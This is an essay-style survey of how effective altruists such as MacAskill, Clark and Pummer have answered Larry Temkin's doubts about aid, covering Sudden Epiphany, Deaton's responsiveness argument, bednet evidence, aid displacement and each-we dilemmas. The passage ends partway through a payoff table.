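# How effective altruists have answered Larry Temkin

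## What Temkin argued and how much effective altruists accept

Larry Temkin is a moral philosopher at Rutgers University who has written on inequality, aid to the poor and what makes one outcome better than another. For many years he supported effective altruism, the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it, within moral side-constraints. A side-constraint is a limit on what a person may do even to bring about a better result, such as a ban on killing one person to save five. He later began to doubt part of what the movement recommends, especially donations to charities that work in the poorest countries, and several of the movement's philosophers have replied.

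Temkin had close ties to the movement. He helped launch the University of Manchester chapter of Giving What We Can with the philosopher Peter Singer, and the Princeton chapter with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. The group's members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they believe most cost-effective. Temkin was the first doctoral student of Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher who supported the movement, and he supervised the thesis of Nick Beckstead, an early leading figure at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In July 2022, on Ben Yeoh's podcast Then Do Better, Temkin described a dinner with Parfit, the economist Angus Deaton, a billionaire and several other philosophers. The dinner gave him bad dreams, and he began to think of ways that giving to charity differs from saving a drowning child.

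Temkin developed those thoughts in the Uehiro Lectures, which he gave at Oxford on 6, 8 and 10 November 2017 (abstracts in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *2017 Lectures*). He turned the third lecture into an article, *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019), in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*. A book with the same title followed on 27 January 2022, according to the institute's notice of the book.

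### The pond and three doubts

The drowning child example comes from Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Someone walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning and can save the child with very little sacrifice. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must do so. Singer generalized from this case that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to prevent it. He concluded that well-off people ought to give some of their disposable income to prevent deaths from famine and cheaply treatable disease, since he did not consider losing that income morally significant.

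Temkin never rejected the judgement about the pond, but in the second lecture he asked how far it carries over to a donation. A donor acts through many other people, some of whom may be corrupt. The needy may be victims of injustice rather than accident, and those responsible for the injustice may profit from the aid.

Temkin makes three arguments against effective altruism. The first is that aid may harm the people it is meant to help, chiefly because, as Deaton argues, outside money can make governments less answerable to their citizens. The second is that donations that are each good may be bad together. The third is that the goodness of an outcome may not be a sum of the benefits and harms in it, in which case "better than" may not be transitive.

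Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B, A is also better than anything that B is better than. Height works this way, and most people assume that goodness does too. If it does not, a donor may be unable to rank the options from best to worst. A related tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives, so it ranks above a grant that is certain to save eight. In Marginal Revolution's *Larry Temkin takes half a red pill* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen gave the extreme example of a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's population and a 49 per cent chance of losing everyone. The expected population is 1.02 times the present one, so anyone who values outcomes by headcount and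 follows expected value should accept the bet, but Cowen doubted that Temkin would.

### Being good and doing the most good

Temkin's pluralism underlies the three doubts. It is the view that outcomes, duties and virtues each give separate reasons for action, so being good is more than producing the best outcome. He developed it in the first lecture and devoted a large part of *Being Good in a World of Need* to it. In a 2023 review, Picchio called it the book's most important contribution.

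The central case is Sudden Epiphany. A reasonably well-off man comes upon a drowning child while wearing an expensive watch that is not waterproof and that he cannot take off. He suddenly realises that if he stays dry he can sell the watch, give the money to an effective aid organisation and save more than one life, so he lets the child drown. The arithmetic is plausible. *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (MacAskill 2019) put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at perhaps as little as a few thousand dollars, and some watches cost several times that.

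Most people think the man acts wrongly, and many would also find fault with his character. Temkin's explanation, as Picchio reports it, is that meeting someone in need of rescue face to face creates a special obligation, which can take precedence over the general duty to do good. Temkin agrees with Singer that distance itself is irrelevant to the general duty. But he holds that the obligation to rescue comes from virtue, from what a decent person is like, and that counting lives does not capture it. Without the impulse to make costly and inefficient rescues, Temkin writes, human life would be "sadder, bleaker, colder, less valuable, and less praiseworthy".

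A consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results alone, can offer another explanation. People who stop to calculate will usually get it wrong or arrive too late, so the habit of diving in saves more lives over time. That may well be true of real ponds, but it does not resolve Sudden Epiphany, because the man's calculation is correct by stipulation and we still judge him almost as harshly.

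The 2019 article gives more cases of the same kind. Rescuers search the rubble for days after an earthquake in case someone has survived, though the money would almost always do more good elsewhere. Most people think a man should save his mother rather than five strangers, and should keep a promise even if breaking it would stop five other people from breaking theirs. Temkin also complains that global health experts and many effective altruists measure aid by the disability-adjusted life year, which counts the healthy life people lose to illness and early death but leaves out fairness, equality, justice and any responsibility the donor may bear for the need.

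In an interview, Yeoh asked Temkin about Britain's National Health Service, which broadly declines treatments that cost more than £30,000 for each year of good-quality life but makes exceptions for premature babies and rare genetic diseases. Temkin would not put a price on a life. He said that fairness and efficiency are different questions, and asked why the choice should be between two groups of patients when other people are buying jets and private islands. That is a reasonable complaint about a society, but it is less help to a donor with a fixed sum to give, who has to choose between charities however other people spend their money.

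Temkin's pluralism can supply reasons for giving as well as against it. It can justify refusing a donation that would do good on balance, for instance when getting aid through means enriching a warlord, although Temkin sets no absolute ban on such dealings. But he also says that people in dire straits should in some cases receive help even if helping may ultimately do more harm than good. This weakens his own first argument, which is based on the harms of aid, because showing that a kind of aid does harm would not settle whether to give it.

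### Whether the definition answers the objection

Effective altruists usually reply that they never claimed effective altruism was the whole of morality. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) describes two projects: working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" provisionally means well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Neither project is a claim about what anyone ought to do. The definition does not say how much people must give, or even that those who give must give where the money does most good. MacAskill considered adding that last claim, with an exception for side-constraints, but left it out. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 70 per cent had wanted a definition without such claims and 20 per cent had wanted one with them. He argues that the resulting definition is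 consistent with any moral view. *Effective altruism*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote with Theron Pummer, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, explicitly limits the project to trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints".

This answers one version of the objection, because the definition doesn't require the man in Sudden Epiphany to let the child drown. He can hold that a child in front of him has first claim on his help, ruin the watch, and ask the next day which charity will do the most with his donation. Clark and Pummer (2019), in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, allow for this when they discuss another of Temkin's drowning cases, saying that perhaps one ought to dive straight in whether or not that produces the best outcome. Singer's principle allows for it too, as Temkin notes, since a failure of virtue could count as a morally significant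 loss. The objection is a problem for a different formula of Singer's, which MacAskill lists among the earlier definitions: "Living a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can." Anyone who believes that has to explain what the man did wrong.

Temkin also seems to have been criticising a stronger view than the one in MacAskill's definition. In the first lecture, he presents effective altruism as the view that the well-off, insofar as they give to charity, should give to the most effective relief and development organisations, which is close to the claim MacAskill left out. By 2019 Temkin was describing the movement as a search for the most efficient "morally permissible" way to promote its goals, and so already granted that it accepts the side-constraints.

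Side-constraints, however, do not fit virtue well. They normally rule out things that one person might do to another, such as killing, stealing or breaking a promise. The man who lets the child drown does none of these, so he breaks no ordinary constraint. One could add a duty of rescue, but many of Temkin's reasons are not prohibitions. He thinks there are moral reasons to help people in person, and to turn down certain jobs even when taking them would most benefit the needy. These reasons vary in strength, and a good person weighs them against the good he could do elsewhere. Turning them all into constraints would leave little room for maximising the good.

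MacAskill recognises the difficulty. He asks whether someone trying to do good must do as much as possible even if this compromises his integrity, or whether a person who has already given most of his resources to effective causes may give a little to a less effective charity he cares about. Any view on this, he writes, "will be highly controversial", and the definition doesn't take one. That is a sensible way to define a project that people with many moral outlooks can join. As a reply to Temkin, it shows that he and MacAskill need not disagree, but not that Temkin is wrong.

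The remaining disagreement is about how large a place the project should have in a good life. Many members believe more than the definition requires. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 per cent described effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity, though MacAskill warns that the respondents were self-selected. Temkin compares a person who excels at doing good efficiently but neglects everything else to an all-round gymnast who cannot make up for failing on every other apparatus by being brilliant on the parallel bars. Effective altruists can accept the comparison and still think that most well-off people fall far short at doing good efficiently.

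### Common ground and reception

Temkin said as much himself, in a letter of 27 July 2018 that Clark and Pummer quote at the end of their reply. He wrote that pursuing the effective altruist project is "likely to be both permissible and laudable" compared with most other things a person might do. He did not think it the most laudable thing to do, or that a truly good person would generally have it as a motive. But he thought that sometimes, and perhaps often, it would be exactly what a good person would and should do. Clark and Pummer agreed that the project is permissible and laudable, and went further, saying they want more people to take it up.

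The two sides also agree that doubts about aid do not excuse the rich. MacAskill argues that Singer's principle is about buying luxuries, and that even if every known development programme did more harm than good, people could still spend the money on other pressing problems. Temkin ends his article by repeating that the well-off are open to serious moral criticism if they ignore the needy, though he finds the question of what they should do "complex, and murky".

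On 8 July 2019, MacAskill wrote that Temkin had become more sympathetic to effective altruism after conversations with him and others, "or at least has a more nuanced view". He was commenting under his post *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. This is MacAskill's impression of Temkin, and the previous year's letter shows that Temkin already thought well of the project. Two and a half years after the comment, Temkin published the book, with its worries about corruption, brain drains and unaccountable governments.

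Reviewers of *Being Good in a World of Need* have mostly placed Temkin near the effective altruism movement. Cowen called him "mostly pro-EA" and urged everyone involved in effective altruism to think about his work. Picchio praised the ethics, found the empirical argument weaker, and concluded that anyone hoping for a devastating critique would not find it there. O'Brien (2025), in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, wrote that Temkin and the effective altruists agree that the affluent have obligations to those in need, but that many effective altruists think it is relatively clear what those obligations are, while Temkin thinks it is far from clear. O'Brien called Temkin's argument for this view patient, careful and rigorous.

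Discussion on the forum was mainly about the article. MacAskill's post of 3 July 2019 presented his reply to it, and one commenter quoted Temkin's admission that he had offered no empirical evidence and asked whether such critiques were worth MacAskill's time. Others argued over whether the movement's donations had grown large enough to have side effects on whole health systems. The book seems to have had no full-length review there. It came up in May 2023 in the comments on Chappell (2023), *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a post about a different collection of criticisms. Erich Grunewald, who had skimmed Temkin's book, pointed out that it came out first and did engage with effective altruists. Maxim Vandaele answered that it covered only global health and development, and that he did not plan to read it because it looked "very long and complicated", though he might listen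 to parts of the lectures.

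## Whether the recommended charities do more harm than good

Temkin's first argument is about the people aid groups hire. A charity that builds clinics or water systems in a poor country wants capable, honest staff, and its donations usually let it pay them more than the government can. Temkin worries that doctors, teachers, engineers and accountants will therefore leave public service, some for jobs as drivers or clerks that waste their training. When the charity closes its local office, they may be used to the better pay and know people who can help them find it abroad. He calls this a "brain and character drain". He complains that the work these people would otherwise have done is easy to overlook because it is harder to measure than the number of wells a charity has dug. He does not claim that the losses generally exceed the gains, and he notes that emigrants send money home.

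### Aid and unresponsive governments

The larger worry comes from Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015. In *The Great Escape* (2013), he compared how much aid poor countries had received with how far they had developed, and found no sign of an overall benefit. He explains this by arguing that people escape poverty for good only under a government that responds to its citizens, and that aid makes governments less responsive.

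Temkin describes several ways the charities could do more harm than good. A corrupt government can charge them for licences, demand bribes or insist that they hire its supporters, and so stay in power without doing much for the public. A government can also leave schools and clinics to foreigners, and blame them when the services fall short. People who pay taxes expect a say in how the government spends the money, but a government with a large income from abroad can tax less, and has more reason to please its donors than its citizens. Economists have made a similar argument about countries with oil or minerals.

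Liberman's *Medical Crowdfunding, Political Marginalization, and Government Responsiveness* sets out three premises that the responsiveness argument requires. They are that suffering can end in the long term only under a responsive government, that a government responds to its citizens only to the extent that it depends on them, and that large amounts of aid remove that dependence. Liberman calls all three controversial and grants them only for the sake of argument.

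Temkin doubts the advice Deaton draws from this, which is to stop giving aid inside the poorest countries and help them from outside. Those countries already have bad governments, so the immediate choice may be between people who suffer under an unresponsive government and people who get some help under one. Many of Deaton's alternatives would benefit people only later. Temkin adds that if the expected long-term gains were large enough, effective altruists would have to endorse Deaton's advice, but that he might still balk because he does not want to sacrifice people now in need "on the altar of need minimization".

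### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill first objects that Temkin's case rests on merely possible harms. By his count, "possible", "may", "might", "can" and their variants appear more than 150 times in Temkin's article, which takes its facts almost entirely from one chapter of Deaton's book. Nearly everything people do might harm someone, so the case against aid depends on how large and how probable the harms and benefits are, and Temkin estimates neither. MacAskill points out that buying goods made in poor countries raises almost all the same worries, since a foreign company may also hire away the best staff or bribe officials. The comparison works well for those two worries but less well for taxation, because a government can tax a foreign company and its workers, whereas aid gives the government a reason to tax less.

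He then turns to economic growth, where he thinks two positions are reasonable. People who trust statistical comparisons between countries should conclude that aid has a modest positive effect. Others should suspend judgement, because there are only about 80 countries to compare and donors may give more to the poorer ones, which would make aid and poverty correlate even if aid did no harm. On either position, no one has shown that aid makes countries poorer.

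But MacAskill's main point is that doubts about growth have little bearing on the charities effective altruists recommend. Aid sceptics mostly write about government aid. Dambisa Moyo, whose *Dead Aid* is among the harshest attacks on aid, wrote that the book was "not concerned with emergency and charity-based aid". Sceptics also mostly write about attempts to make economies grow, and aid's record in health is much better. MacAskill estimates that the eradication of smallpox has saved more than 60 million lives since 1980, and says that international aid provided a third of the money. Deaton grants the point in the book Temkin relies on: "I have already made that case for aid directed toward health." William Easterly, another economist known for criticising aid, also lists smallpox, river blindness and measles vaccination among its successes.

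The eradication of smallpox is also a problem for the responsiveness argument as Liberman states it. The disease disappeared from countries with good and bad governments alike and has not returned, so ending at least one kind of preventable suffering did not require better government. The same may not hold for diseases that need treatment year after year.

Finally, MacAskill argues that donors should ask about the best programmes available, since nobody has to fund the average one. Similarly, knowing how often herbal remedies work in general would tell us little about whether turmeric relieves depression. This is surely right, and it moves the argument to particular charities.

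### The case of bednets

MacAskill's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets. He relies on GiveWell, an organisation that researches charities and recommends those it thinks save or improve the most lives per dollar. In 2019 he gave a cost of a few thousand dollars per life, which was the low end of what he thought possible. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) reports an average of $5,500 per life saved for the grants GiveWell directed to the foundation from 2022 to 2024. The averages for GiveWell's four top programmes range from $3,500 to $5,500.

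Good evidence supports the direct benefit of treated bed nets. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (2018) pooled five randomised trials with about 200,000 participants and found that the nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17 per cent. That is 5.6 lives a year for every thousand children protected (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 7.6). The trials ran between 1987 and 2001, and many mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide. The reviewers thought it unclear how much this matters and did not lower their rating of the evidence. A more recent analysis of 25 studies, which its publisher announced under the title *Global study confirms mosquito nets remain a powerful weapon against malaria*, found that nets reduced malaria cases in Africa by between 29 and 40 per cent, but warned that resistance threatens their long-term value.

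GiveWell has newer evidence on deaths, from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where provinces hand out nets at different times. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) compares households near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. The campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths. The same survey showed how fast the nets wear out. Just after a campaign, more than 80 per cent of children under one slept under a net. After two years about half did, and the predicted figure after three years is about 20 per cent.

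MacAskill also discusses the harms GiveWell had looked into by 2019. Some people were fishing with the nets, whose fine mesh could deplete fish stocks. The evidence came from a single study on Lake Tanganyika, which did not link the nets to any depletion. The foundation's own surveys found over 80 per cent of its nets hanging six months after delivery. Other donors might have paid for some of the nets anyway, and GiveWell reduces its estimates to allow for that. For example, it expects the Congo grant to pay for 92 million nets and avert about 67,000 deaths, but thinks only 46 million of the nets are additional. Saving lives probably raises the population slightly, though whether that is good or bad depends on unsettled questions in ethics.

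Other possible harms had not been ruled out. The nets probably add to insecticide resistance. Free nets may put local sellers out of business, and the campaigns may draw skilled workers from other jobs, a small-scale version of the brain drain Temkin describes. MacAskill concedes that nobody can be certain the foundation does more good than harm, but he concludes that the direct benefits are very large and that there is "no solid extant case" for serious long-run damage.

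This evidence does not settle Deaton's worry, though. A bednet trial compares places that have nets with places that do not, and both normally have the same national government. If foreign nets made that government a little less attentive to everyone, the trial would not detect it. The comparison across Congolese borders has the same limit. The trials can establish the benefit of nets, but ruling out this harm requires looking at governments.

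### Whether charity differs from official aid

Deaton himself does not accept how effective altruists use his remarks on health. In an interview with the podcaster Julia Galef, he said that "giving aid in other countries from outside is almost always a mistake", and that he meant aid to individuals as well as to governments. He asked Galef to imagine a man who keeps his wife in misery. Giving her money will not help, because her husband will take it, and a government that plunders its people will likewise take what foreigners give them.

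When Galef asked about bednets, he conceded that health aid is "probably less subject to this critique" and called nets an intermediate case. But he also said that health services provided from outside make a country's own services much worse, and that the randomised trials never account for such side effects. He said there was plenty of evidence for this, but in the published excerpts he mentions only a long-running debate among health experts.

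The story of the husband applies better to cash than to bednets. A government can tax or steal money, but it has little to gain from taking a used bednet, and it cannot confiscate a child's immunity to measles. But it can stop buying nets and vaccines once foreigners supply them. Temkin says in his book that most development economists would regard official and charitable aid as differing in degree, not in kind, so that the problems of either would apply to the other. Picchio points out that Temkin cites no literature for this, only his own survey of the field. Deaton remarks in passing in his book that charities' schools and clinics "may" free up government funds, which Picchio calls possible but hardly decisive.

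Health economists have studied whether aid displaces governments' own health spending. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) describes an analysis by Lu and colleagues, who found that governments cut this spending by at least 43 cents for each extra dollar of health aid between 1995 and 2006. Several later researchers found displacement only where the aid passed through the recipient government.

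In *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, Federspiel and Borghi (2026) compared health aid that went through the recipient's public sector with aid that went through charities, civil society groups and private bodies, using data on 105 low- and middle-income countries from 2005 to 2019. A 10 per cent rise in public-sector aid was associated with a fall of about 0.25 per cent in the government's own health spending the following year, both measured as shares of national income. They found no such fall for aid through charities and private bodies.

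This is the best available evidence on Temkin's footnote, and it favours MacAskill, but only weakly. The fall is small, only just statistically significant, and absent when the researchers measure spending per person instead. Failing to find an effect of charitable aid also doesn't show that there is none, and a government's health budget reflects only part of what Deaton means by responsiveness. Still, if charities led governments to neglect their responsibilities on a large scale, this evidence would probably show some sign of it.

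Even where displacement occurs, patients may not be worse off. *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, found that most of the evidence shows health aid improves health. The few studies that looked at diverted funds found no effect on health outcomes.

Charity may also become harder to distinguish from official aid. The Congo grant covers all 26 provinces for three years. GiveWell believes earlier campaigns there were late because the government lacked the money to plan a full round. GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026, and is exploring partnerships with the Global Fund and Gavi, two large health funds funded mostly by governments. In 2019, MacAskill could treat the recommended charities as small additions to a health system. A donor who supplies nets to a whole country is harder to treat that way,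 and arguments about the effects of official aid apply to such a donor more directly.

### When Deaton is right

Much of the last third of Temkin's book considers what would follow if Deaton is right that aid weakens a country's institutions. Picchio would rather ask under what conditions he is right. The evidence mainly concerns official aid and economic growth, and Deaton exempts much health aid from his criticism. "Vertical" health programmes, which target a single disease, may still hold back the general health service a country needs in the long run, though Deaton discusses this only briefly. A donor who asks Picchio's question need not accept or reject aid as a whole, and Temkin himself seems to reason this way when he gives practical advice.

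Liberman's article gives a partial answer. Some people, such as refugees, undocumented immigrants and people in slavery, have no vote and pay no tax. A government that cares only about its own survival has no direct reason to respond to them, with or without aid, so aid aimed narrowly at them cannot make it less responsive to them. But Liberman warns that such aid might hide their need from voters who could have pressed the government to help them.

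Liberman also extends the argument to rich countries. Americans who pay for a neighbour's cancer treatment through a crowdfunding site may weaken the demand for public health insurance. A survey of such appeals found more of them than expected in states that had declined to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. That is weak support for the argument, since poor insurance would lead people to crowdfund even if crowdfunding had no effect on politics. But hardly anyone would conclude that the neighbour should go without treatment, and Liberman does not. Anyone who thinks the same reasoning justifies withholding bednets has to explain how the two cases differ.

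### What governments did when aid fell

In 2013 Murray, Dieleman, Lu and colleagues wrote in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* that nobody knew whether governments that spend less on health when aid rises will spend more when it falls. In 2025 donors cut aid sharply enough for economists to observe how governments reacted. Health aid fell by about 21 per cent that year, mostly because the United States cut its share by 67 per cent, according to *Financing the transition*.

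Early evidence suggests that most governments in sub-Saharan Africa have not responded to aid cuts with reforms. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) examines countries where American aid had been worth at least 0.5 per cent of national income, using budget documents from the 18 that had published recent ones. Governments usually present these budgets in June, several months after the United States paused its programmes. Twelve of the 18 mentioned the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed to raise revenue in response. Tanzania raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications and travel tickets, among other things, while Sierra Leone did not specify its measures. No government moved money from lower priorities to protect health.

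Biniam Bedasso's *How African Governments Responded to the 2025 Aid Shock* (Center for Global Development, 2026) examines 442 government statements, plans and decisions from 2024 and 2025, covering all 54 African countries. Bedasso scored each for how directly it concerned the aid cuts and how much it committed the government to do, then subtracted each country's 2024 score from its 2025 score. South Africa, which moved quickly to keep its HIV programmes running, ranked highest. Most of the countries that depend heavily on aid ranked in the lower half, and Bedasso found it slightly surprising that they were also "saying little" about the cuts.

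Deaton's supporters could take this as confirmation, since he thinks governments that have relied on aid for decades will have stopped attending to their citizens. Bedasso's simpler explanation is that these governments have less money and fewer capable officials. Choosing between the explanations would require comparing equally poor countries with different histories of aid, which neither study does. Both studies also cover only the first year and can miss what governments did without publicity. Bedasso's scores favour countries with active online media, although subtracting the 2024 score should correct for some of that.

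The findings count more clearly against Deaton's advice than against his diagnosis. So far, there is little evidence that governments soon step in once donors withdraw. Even Nigeria, which approved an extra $200 million for health, was facing a loss of about $597 million, according to *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030*. Deaton's argument is about the long term, so reform may still come, but people will die in the meantime, and Temkin was reluctant to accept such deaths for the sake of later reform. *Financing the transition* cites a forecast of 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 under a mild version of the cuts to all official aid.

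### If every development programme failed

The evidence so far favors MacAskill's argument about bednets, at least for a single donation. The benefit of bednets is large and well measured, while researchers have looked for signs that charitable aid harms government and found little evidence of it. Temkin, however, thinks the harm may appear only when many people give.

MacAskill thinks Singer's conclusion would hold even if all development aid failed, because money spent on luxuries could go to other causes. He lists what $10,000 might do, but warns that the estimates are highly uncertain. It might spare people a total of 20 years of unnecessary prison without making the public less safe, or spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages. It could also pay for policy work to prevent pandemics or make the international order fairer. To refute Singer, a critic would have to show that none of these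 does much good at little cost to the giver.

Singer made a similar argument in a Boston Review reply to Deaton and other critics. He wrote that evidence that another strategy works better cannot refute effective altruism, because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy.

This seems sound as a defence of the duty to give, which Temkin has never denied. It does not defend the Against Malaria Foundation, and the alternatives have to pass the same tests. Randomised trials cannot easily settle whether policy work succeeds, and lobbying can have side effects too. The fallback also brings MacAskill closer to Deaton than the rest of his article suggests. Deaton told Galef that effective altruists would do more good by campaigning in Washington or London against the arms trade than by digging wells in the Sahel, and he also wants fairer trade rules and cheaper drug patents. These are ways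 of making the international order fairer, which is already on MacAskill's list.

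## Whether donations that are each good can be harmful together

Deaton concedes that the early vaccination campaigns against smallpox and polio may have been worth their costs. Temkin asks why Deaton doesn't then simply tell donors to find and fund programmes that do more good than harm. Temkin answers with his second argument against effective altruism, which is that many donations can do harm together even if each does more good than harm. If so, Deaton could accept what effective altruists say about a single donation for bednets and still oppose funding bednets.

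Parfit called this an each-we dilemma. Each person does what is best individually, but together they produce a worse result. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners shortens his own sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but each serves ten years if both confess and two if neither does. Temkin adds everyday cases, such as farmers who each earn more by bringing more crops to market, but who make the price collapse if they all do so.

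The prisoners and the farmers each act in their own interest. Effective altruists share an aim, so it is harder to see how they could hinder each other. Parfit had shown that people who follow ordinary moral duties can end up in an each-we dilemma. Temkin argues that people who all want the best outcome can also end up in one if they accept a certain principle about burdens.

### Spreading a burden thinly

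According to the Disperse Additional Burdens View, a larger total burden spread thinly over very many people is generally better than a smaller total that falls heavily on a few. Temkin illustrates it with an aid group that can either give a village farming equipment, which would keep 1,000 people from hunger for fifty years, or give 4,000,000 people enough grain for a week. The equipment would prevent 2.6 million weeks of hunger, fewer than the grain's 4 million, but many people think the equipment does more good, because a single week makes little difference to anyone's life.

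Weeks without hunger are a poor measure of well-being, which weakens the example. Fifty years of enough food may let someone go to school, work and raise healthy children, and so benefit that person far more than a single week of enough food each would benefit 2,600 people combined. If so, the equipment does more good in total, and someone who simply adds up well-being will choose it too.

Temkin's other case is Lollipops for Life. In outcome A, countless people live long, very satisfying lives, and one innocent person suffers agony for eighty years before a slow and lonely death. In outcome B, the innocent person has a full, rich life, and each of the others has one fewer lick of a lollipop. Total utilitarians hold that the outcome with more total well-being is better, so they must say that A is better if enough people enjoy the extra lick. Most people find that absurd. Temkin concludes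 that, at least for some comparisons, most people reject adding up well-being in favour of principles like the Disperse Additional Burdens View.

### The reservoir

The principle leads to a dilemma when many people apply it. In one example, Uhuru is walking past a reservoir where a child is drowning. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in with the watch on, its battery will leak toxic chemicals into water that a million people drink.

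In *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, Clark and Pummer put numbers on the harms, which Temkin does not do. They suppose that brain damage is a burden of 10,000 for the child, and that the battery puts a burden of 1 on each of the million drinkers. The total harm from the pollution is then a hundred times the harm to the child, but no drinker will notice much. The Disperse Additional Burdens View therefore implies that Uhuru produces the better outcome by diving straight in.

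Suppose that 30,000 other people each face the same choice at the same reservoir. Each can reason as Uhuru did, whatever the rest do, since one more battery adds only 1 to anyone's burden. But 30,000 batteries put a burden of 30,000 on every drinker. If they had all paused to take off their watches, 30,000 children would have suffered a burden of 10,000 each, and nobody else would have suffered. If the rescued children also drink from the reservoir, even they end up worse off than if their rescuers had paused.

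Temkin thinks that donors may be in Uhuru's position. A donor might save a life while making the government only very slightly less responsive to each of its millions of citizens, so she can reasonably conclude that she does more good than harm. Deaton takes what Temkin calls the "30,000 foot view" and looks at the combined effect of all the donations on the government. Singer had suggested that people may have to give more because so many others give too little. Temkin points out that Deaton's view is nearly the opposite, that people may have to give less because so many others are giving.

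### Clark and Pummer's objections

Clark and Pummer first offer other explanations for why we want Uhuru to dive in. As in Sudden Epiphany, we may be responding to a duty to rescue someone face to face, or to the usefulness of diving in without stopping to think. People also tend to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people, which Parfit considered a mistake.

Lollipops for Life has other explanations too. One is that no number of lollipop licks is as good as a flourishing life. Another is that the well-being of the worst-off matters more than that of others. Someone can hold either view and reject total utilitarianism without needing the Disperse Additional Burdens View.

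In the reservoir case, suppose that everyone starts equally well off and that Uhuru cares most about whoever is worst off. She will dive in, because a child with brain damage is worse off than someone drinking slightly polluted water. But after 10,000 batteries, each drinker bears as large a burden as a brain-damaged child would, and one more battery makes a million people still worse off, so the next rescuer should take off the watch. Concern for the worst off therefore explains our reaction to the single rescue without implying that 30,000 such rescues would be right.

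Clark and Pummer's next objection is that Temkin's principle conflicts with Anonymity, the principle that who in particular has which level of well-being makes no difference to how good an outcome is. They compare two outcomes for the same ten people:

| Person | Level in A | Level in B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| P2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| P3 | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| P4 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
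| P5 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| P6 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| P7 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| P8 | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| P9 | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| P10 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

Choosing B leaves P10 8 units worse off, while choosing A leaves each of the other nine people 2 units worse off, or 18 in all. If 8 is a substantial burden and 2 a small one, the Disperse Additional Burdens View favours A. But the levels in A run from 1 to 10 and those in B from 2 to 11. The worst-off person in B is therefore better off than the worst-off person in A, and the same holds at every rank above, so B is better if it doesn't matter who is at which level.

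The table can have any number of rows, so it would not help Temkin for long to answer that his principle concerns a vastly larger number of people and that nine is not vastly more than one. With a million people, one of them loses 999,998 units under B and each of the others gains 2, and B is still better than A at every position from the bottom to the top.

He could also give up Anonymity. P10 falls from the top of the scale almost to the bottom, and some people will think that this counts against B. Clark and Pummer allow that this could be a principle about how to act, since Anonymity only concerns which outcome is better. But moving the Disperse Additional Burdens View from outcomes to duties would not solve the reservoir problem, because the rescuers would still poison the water together when each did what she ought to do. The problem would instead become one of the conflicts between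 duties that Parfit had already described, and would no longer be a flaw in the aim of producing the best outcome.

### Whether each outcome has a fixed value

Clark and Pummer's last objection is about the nature of goodness. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what the outcome contains. Each outcome then has a single degree of goodness, and one outcome is better than another exactly when its degree is higher. Temkin rejects this in favour of the Essentially Comparative View, on which the goodness of some outcomes depends on which alternatives they are compared with. The Disperse Additional Burdens View fits the Essentially Comparative View more naturally, because the size of a burden depends on what the person would have had otherwise. For example, P10's 2 units in outcome B are a heavy loss only compared with the 10 in A.

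Clark and Pummer can prove that dilemmas like the reservoir never arise if the Internal Aspects View is true. Suppose a group can bring about any of a finite number of outcomes. On this view each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness, so at least one of them, O, is as good as any the group can produce. If one member could have done better than O by acting differently while the others acted as they did, the group could have produced a better outcome than O, which is a contradiction. So when the group does as well as it can, every member is also doing as well as he or she can.

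The proof is valid, but it assumes that every outcome has a fixed degree of goodness. Temkin denies this, so he need not accept that any of the group's outcomes is the best.

Clark and Pummer claim only that Temkin's each-we dilemmas cannot arise for a project that assumes the Internal Aspects View, and they argue that effective altruism is such a project. Effective altruists count lives saved or children treated for worms, and multiply those amounts by probabilities to find the expected value of a donation. The amounts don't depend on what the alternatives are. This is a fair description of the movement's methods but a limited defence of them, because if the Internal Aspects View is false, a project that depends on it has a larger problem than each-we dilemmas. Clark and Pummer doubt that anyone has given strong enough reasons to reject the view, but they don't argue the point in their article.

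Even on their own assumptions, effective altruists can do badly together. The proof shows that everyone can do what is individually best when the group does as well as it can. It doesn't show that the group will get there. Clark and Pummer give a familiar example, in which the numbers are the value of the outcome for everyone:

| | You do nothing | You do X |
|---|---|---|
| I do nothing | 0 | −10 |
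| I do X | −10 | 10 |

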